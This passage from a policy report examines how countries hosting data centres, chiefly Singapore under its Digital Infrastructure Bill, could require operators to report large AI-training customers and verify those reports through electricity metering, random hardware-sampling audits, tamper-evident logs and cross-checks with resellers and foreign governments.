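A foreign operator can't avoid these rules by staying abroad. To get either licence, it needs an office in Singapore and normally at least one director or manager who lives there or is a citizen or permanent resident. Operating without a licence carries a fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 a day if the company continues after conviction. A company that breaks a licence condition can lose its licence or be ordered to pay up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

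The thresholds still miss some sites that could host a large AI customer. A site just under 3 MW can run about 2,100 Nvidia H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and network. That is nearly three times the US threshold of 760.

The data centre licence also goes to whoever has the most control over how the building operates. In a rented building, that may be the landlord, who doesn't know the cloud's customers. The cloud company needs its own licence only if it earns enough from users in Singapore and losing its service would disrupt many businesses. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), explains that the government set the thresholds with such disruption in mind. A company that rents thousands of chips to a single foreign developer might meet neither test.

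A shell company could bring its cloud provider closer to needing a licence, because the bill counts any company registered or incorporated in Singapore as a user there. Rent paid by Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, would count towards the S$100 million licensing threshold wherever its engineers were.

### Whether the regulator can ask for customers' names

Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill does not require operators to report who their customers are. A data centre operator must report on its own compliance each year, and must tell IMDA within seven days of learning that someone has acquired 5% of its shares or votes. Some companies wanted a higher threshold, but MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) describes 5% as a common benchmark in finance, telecommunications and energy.

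A host could still borrow some of the ownership wording for a rule about customers. The bill defines an "indirect controller" as someone whose wishes a company's directors habitually follow, or who can determine its policy, even without owning any shares. A company like Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business to Apex, might then have to name Apex as well as its shareholders.

IMDA can demand information too, but what it can get depends on why it is asking:

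- **To find out whether a company needs a licence.** The company can refuse to hand over anything that a contract requires it to keep secret.
- **To check that a licence holder is complying.** A contract is no longer an excuse, and the bill protects the company from liability for breaking one. The company can still refuse if a law protects the information.
- **To deal with an emergency.** The minister can override both contracts and other laws, and anyone who disobeys faces up to ten years in prison. But the emergency must come from a threat to the continuity of a major service, so a secret training run that disturbed nobody wouldn't qualify.

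None of these purposes fits an official who simply wants to know who is training a model. IMDA could probably create one, because the bill lets it attach any conditions it chooses to a licence and change them later:

1. IMDA proposes a condition that operators report every customer above 12 million TPP, and gives them at least 28 days to comment.
2. It adopts the condition and orders the operators to comply.
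3. Customer records are now relevant to compliance, so its officers can demand them.
4. An operator that leaves out a customer risks the fine of up to 10% of turnover.

Operators could ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister. They might also argue in court that parliament passed the law to keep services running and save energy, purposes that have little to do with identifying AI developers. The government's description of its aims would support that argument. A host writing a new law should avoid the problem by naming customer reporting in the statute.

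It should also attach the largest penalty to the duty to report accurately. Under Singapore's bill, a company that ignores a written direction can be fined at most S$100,000, and knowingly giving IMDA false information carries a fine of up to S$10,000, a year in prison or both. Both fines are trivial for a hyperscaler, although the prison sentence would matter to its managers. If the licence condition requires reports to be accurate as well as punctual, a false report can cost the company 10% of its turnover.

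### The United Kingdom and other hosts

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) is a similar proposed law. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centres of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company uses the site only for its own business. It also covers cloud providers unless they are small, and it applies to both foreign and British companies. At 1.4 kW per chip, 760 H100s need about 1.06 MW, so the bill would cover nearly any commercial site that could hold such a customer. Newer chips need less power for the same computing. About 333 of Nvidia's B200s reach 12 million TPP but need only about 0.7 MW, which is below the 1 MW threshold.

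The UK government says data centre operators will have to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, and satisfy "structured information requirements", which could mean an address and a power figure or much more. The bill has separate clauses on what operators must provide, what regulators can demand and what ministers can gather for national security. Whether the authorities can get customers' names depends on the final wording of these clauses and on the regulations that follow. The House of Commons was still considering amendments on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The same article describes a wider duty to tell customers about serious incidents. An operator would need an up-to-date contact list to do that, but the list might name only the reseller and not the reseller's customers.

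An official in Japan, South Korea, Canada or Malaysia would need to check the same points in national law:

- Does it cover the cloud operator, or only the owner of the building?
- Does it apply to a company with no local office?
- For what purposes can the regulator demand records?
- Can a contract or a foreign law excuse a refusal?

If the existing law does well on all four, a new licence condition may be enough. Otherwise the host needs a new statute.

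### When the operator can't or won't answer

The local subsidiary may truthfully say that it doesn't have the records, because the parent company's staff run the customer database from California. Singapore's bill lets officers ask where a missing document is, but learning that it is in California doesn't give them access to it. The host country can prevent the problem by licensing the company that controls the database, or by making the subsidiary keep a copy of the records showing which account had which chips over time. The copy can use account numbers, with the names in a separate file.

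Confidentiality is easier to deal with. Under a statute like Singapore's, a company such as Datasection would have no contractual reason to withhold its end customer's name from a regulator. Commercial contracts often already allow disclosures that the law requires. The host should promise secrecy in return, as Singapore does by making it a crime for officials to leak what they learn.

Foreign law is a more serious obstacle. The US Stored Communications Act probably doesn't stop an American operator from giving ordinary customer records to a foreign government. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without permission. A Chinese cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might claim that a regulator counts as such a body. Singapore's bill could make this claim harder to reject, because it excuses licence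 holders from disclosing information protected by "any law" and doesn't specify whether foreign law is included. A host country should limit the excuse to its own law. It can also reduce the conflict by requiring operators to create and keep the records locally, since the Chinese ban applies to data stored in China.

Washington might pressure the host directly, for instance by adding it to the list of countries that need a licence for almost any advanced chip. But Washington has just told data centres to investigate who owns their large customers, so it would be awkward to argue that a host shouldn't see the same names. Washington would probably resist more over American customers, because it has strong reasons to protect their business secrets.

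A host could also ask the operator for a copy of any licence application it has sent to BIS. US confidentiality rules bind American officials, but a company can normally share its own application.

Some customers are governments, and a foreign defence ministry may forbid the operator to mention its contract. States protect their own secrets in the same way. The UK bill exempts data centre services run by the intelligence agencies, and commercial services for the government to the extent that they handle secret material. The host could let operators withhold such a customer's name but still require them to report the type and number of its chips. An entry might then read "government customer, Country A, 4,000 H100s, name withheld". Officials could still add up the site's chips and decide whether to host that customer.

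### The threat to build elsewhere

Operators can respond to a demand for customers' names by threatening to build their next data centre in another country. The threat is plausible for AI training because no user is waiting for a response, so the chips can be almost anywhere with enough power. During the debate on Singapore's bill, the MPs Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked whether the new requirements could drive investment to regional rivals. Malaysia, just across the strait, has recently had a data-centre boom.

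Singapore's government argues the opposite. AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, the minister who spoke for the bill, said clear rules make long-term investment safer. Ministers usually make such claims about their own laws, so companies' actions are better evidence. The government published the draft bill in July 2026, and in August it awarded 200 MW of new capacity to four operators. The ministry's summary of 25 responses to the draft records requests for more time and a higher ownership threshold, but no threats to leave.

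This is only slightly encouraging for other hosts. The companies may have applied for the capacity before they saw the draft, and the government wrote the summary. More importantly, the draft didn't require operators to name their customers, so this case doesn't show how they would react to such a requirement.

An operator that wants to leave also has fewer places to go than it did a year ago. Thailand froze approvals for new data centres in 2026, and Spain and Australia are preparing legislation, Lee reports. The United Kingdom plans to test what data centres contribute to local communities and the country's economic interests, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt announces new Data Centre Covenant* (2026). These measures have other aims, such as saving electricity and water, but they show that host countries can set terms. Under the US rule of November 2026, a non-American company needs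 a licence to move even its own advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia.

Moving existing chips is expensive. If 10,000 accelerators that rent for $2 an hour each are out of use for 30 days, the operator loses $14.4 million in rent, before it pays for transport or a new building. Its threat to go elsewhere is therefore much more credible for sites it hasn't built yet.

Reporting may drive away customers who want secrecy, though the paperwork itself is unlikely to deter anyone because it costs very little compared with the rent. A hyperscaler with thousands of customers could withstand losing the secretive ones, but a company like Datasection, which depends on one intermediary, might have to follow its customer to another country.

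The host government has the most leverage before it grants land, power or a licence. Singapore can choose who receives its limited data-centre capacity, and it can later reduce the power that a licence allows. An operator may doubt that the government would close a data centre, because that would hurt every customer in it, but a threat to take away 10 MW of spare capacity is more credible. An operator that wants to surrender its licence must also give six months' notice and get IMDA's consent, which gives officials time to collect its records.

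A country with scarce electricity and a queue of operators applying to build data centres can probably insist on customer reports. A country still trying to attract its first large data centre has much less leverage, and would do better to agree on a common rule with its neighbours.

### Comparing the reports with the electricity meter

The easiest way to check the reports is to compare them with the site's electricity use. A host country like Singapore would already have some of the data, because its efficiency rules will measure how much of a site's power goes to the computers rather than to cooling.

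Suppose a site draws 100 MW on average over 30 days, and 80 MW of it reaches the servers. With 1.4 kilowatts for each accelerator, the calculation is:

80,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 57,000 accelerators

57,000 × 24 hours × 30 days ≈ 41 million accelerator-hours

Officials can compare this estimate with the total the operator reports for all its customers, including small ones, its own AI division and any customer whose name it has withheld. If the reports add up to only 29 million hours, or 40,000 accelerators, they are clearly incomplete. Even if the estimate is 10% too high, more than 11,000 accelerators remain unexplained.

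Smaller omissions are much harder to find. An error of 10% is about 5,700 accelerators, over seven times the threshold of 760, so several customers that should be in the reports could be missing without anyone noticing. At 40% of top speed, 5,700 H100s could train a model above the European threshold in about 51 days.

A 10% error is also easy to make. The site has about 61,500 accelerators if each really uses 1.3 kilowatts, but about 53,300 if each uses 1.5 kilowatts. Chips draw much less when idle, so a site with many idle chips can have the same meter reading as a smaller, busier one. The meter must also include any power that the site generates for itself.

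To notice 760 missing accelerators among 57,000, officials would need to get the error below about 1.3%, which isn't realistic for a whole site. Measuring smaller areas would make the gap easier to detect. With a 10% error, a missing customer of that size starts to become detectable only in a hall with fewer than 7,600 accelerators, where the servers use less than about 10.6 MW. The 80 MW site would need at least eight separately metered areas, and the auditor would need to know which accounts were in each. The auditor can do this comparison at the site, so the government's central register can still leave out hall numbers.

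An operator can hide a customer by adding its hours to those of another customer that it does report. The metered electricity still matches the reported hours, even though some of them are listed under the wrong name. Better meters wouldn't solve this, because even a meter that could recognise training wouldn't show which of the two customers was doing it.

### Auditing the operator's records

An auditor can find the missing customer in the operator's own records, but only by starting in the right place. It is natural to pick a few customers from the report, read their contracts and recalculate their hours. This can expose a wrong number, but it will never find a customer that the operator left out. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the hardware:

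1. The auditor builds a list of the site's accelerators from import records, purchase invoices and a count in the hall.
2. A computer picks chips and hours from this list at random.
3. For each pick, the operator shows from its control plane which account had the chip in that hour.
4. The auditor checks that the account is in the report, or that it and any linked accounts are too small to need reporting.
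5. If the operator says the chip was idle, broken or in use by its own staff, the auditor looks for other evidence, such as a repair record or the power use of that rack.

This needs surprisingly few picks. If a hidden customer has a certain share of the chips throughout the period, the chance of finding it is:

1 − (1 − share)^number of picks

If a customer has 760 of 57,000 accelerators (1.33%), an auditor making 100 random picks has a 74% chance of landing on at least one of the customer's chips, and 224 picks raise that to 95%. If the customer had the chips for only 14 days of a 90-day quarter, the auditor would need about 1,440 picks to reach 95%. That is still manageable when the records are in a database and software can do most of the checking. The electricity check would not reveal the customer in either case.

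The calculation assumes that the records are true. An operator that knows an audit is coming could rewrite them, so the host should require a daily digital fingerprint of the log. This is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. The authority can store the code without seeing any customer's name. At the audit, the operator produces the log and the auditor recalculates the code. If the two codes differ, somebody has changed the log since the first one was calculated.

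A fingerprint doesn't help if the operator entered a false name, so the auditor needs to trace some of the entries it picks to the invoice, the bank payment and the sign-in records. An operator can invent an account name fairly easily, but if a different company is paying the bill, the operator also has to explain why.

Singapore's bill contains most of the powers for such an audit. IMDA can order one and choose the auditor, and its officers can inspect a site, take measurements and copy records to check whether information they received is correct. The officers need the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant to enter. As drafted, the bill would have an audit cover security, resilience and efficiency, so IMDA would first have to add the customer-reporting condition.

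The operator should not choose its own auditor, because an auditor who finds a hidden customer may lose the next contract. A small host may struggle to find anyone else with the right skills, because people who understand a hyperscaler's control plane often work for one, and an operator won't want a competitor's former staff reading its customer list. Two or three hosts could share a team of auditors and bar its members from working for operators for a year or two afterwards.

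The audit is also limited in buildings where customers bring their own servers. Companies told Singapore's government that operators might not own or manage these machines and have limited knowledge of when customers replace them. The government agreed and will not apply the law's security rules to customers' equipment outside the operator's control. In such a building, the landlord can tell the auditor who rents the space and how much power they use, but the control-plane records belong to the customer. A customer that rents out the chips should therefore have to report as an operator itself.

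### Matching reports with one another

An operator's report can be checked against reports from resellers and developers. Suppose an operator reports that it rented 5,000 accelerators to a reseller for 90 days, or 10.8 million accelerator-hours. The reseller reports three customers, who used 9 million hours between them. The missing 1.8 million hours equal about 830 accelerators in constant use. The reseller may have left out a customer large enough to be reportable, or it may have failed to rent out those hours. The operator can help determine whether the accelerators were idle, because idle chips use less power and send little data.

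Officials can compare developers' reports with operators' in the same way, although failed experiments may explain a large gap. A mismatch is more suspicious when a developer announces a large model and says it was trained in the host's cloud region, but no operator there has reported a customer large enough to have trained it.

Matching the operator's reports against the customer's works best when a company is careless or only one of the two is lying. If both agree on a false story, their reports will match. The host can make this riskier by asking them separately, at different times, for details they would have to invent together, such as the dates on which chips failed and the operator replaced them. It can also protect employees who come forward. Singapore's investigation into server fraud began with an anonymous tip, and the country's new bill keeps informers' names out of court in most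 cases.

### Asking the home state

The home state may have evidence that the host can't get from the operator. American officials receive licence applications that list some large customers, and can question the parent company. The host can read the meter and enter the building. American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed together in 2025, which shows that the two countries can already cooperate on a single case.

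Regular exchange of information between governments needs a legal basis. Singapore's bill would allow IMDA to give information to a foreign government under an agreement, normally only if that government promises to keep it confidential and the disclosure isn't likely to harm the public interest. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the United Kingdom has committed to share information under its own bill only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States. The United Kingdom could therefore exchange information with the United States about an American operator, but perhaps not with Singapore about the subsidiary that holds the account.

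The host should avoid sending its whole register to the home state, because that would tell the US government which American, European and local companies were training models, and some of them would move to a host that kept that information private. It could instead ask a narrow question, such as how many customers the home state knows of with more than 12 million TPP in a particular building. If the answer is three and the operator has reported two, the host can check that building for a third.

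The home state's answer isn't neutral evidence either, because American officials may want to protect an American operator or may care only about customers linked to China. If they say they know of no problem, the host should still carry out its own audit.

### Signs of a false or incomplete report

The most useful warning signs come from comparing two records that different people wrote:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
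|---|---|---|
| The reports cover far fewer chips than customs records or a count in the hall | Chips are in storage, or have gone to another site | Serial numbers and delivery papers |
| Several customers rent just under the threshold | The operator sells a standard package of that size | Owners, payers and traffic between the accounts |
| Chips are "idle" or "under repair" for weeks while their racks draw full power | The operator is testing them | Test logs and repair records |
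| One customer leaves, and a new company takes the same chips the same day | The operator had a waiting list | Whether the administrators or the payer are the same |
| A customer declares inference, but its servers send almost nothing to the internet | It is processing its own documents | The operator's measurements of the workload |
| A reseller's only customer is another reseller | It is a wholesaler | The next company's report |
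| The log has gaps, or its fingerprint has changed | Equipment failed, or staff corrected an error | Backups and invoices for those days |
| The figures are identical every quarter | A dedicated cluster has one long contract | Whether the log shows any broken chips |

The last sign, a log with no accelerator replacements, is easy to overlook because it makes the report look tidy. In a cluster with thousands of accelerators, some will fail every month, so such a log probably comes from a spreadsheet rather than from the control plane.

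An official who sees one of these signs should begin with a written question. Most answers will give an innocent explanation, and a false answer gives the host country a clear offence to investigate. If the answer doesn't fit the other records, the official should take a larger random sample and then seek a warrant.

The powers have to be in place before a suspicion arises. IMDA would have to give operators at least 28 days' notice of a new reporting condition, and a customer with 9,200 B200s could train a model above the European threshold in 14 days.
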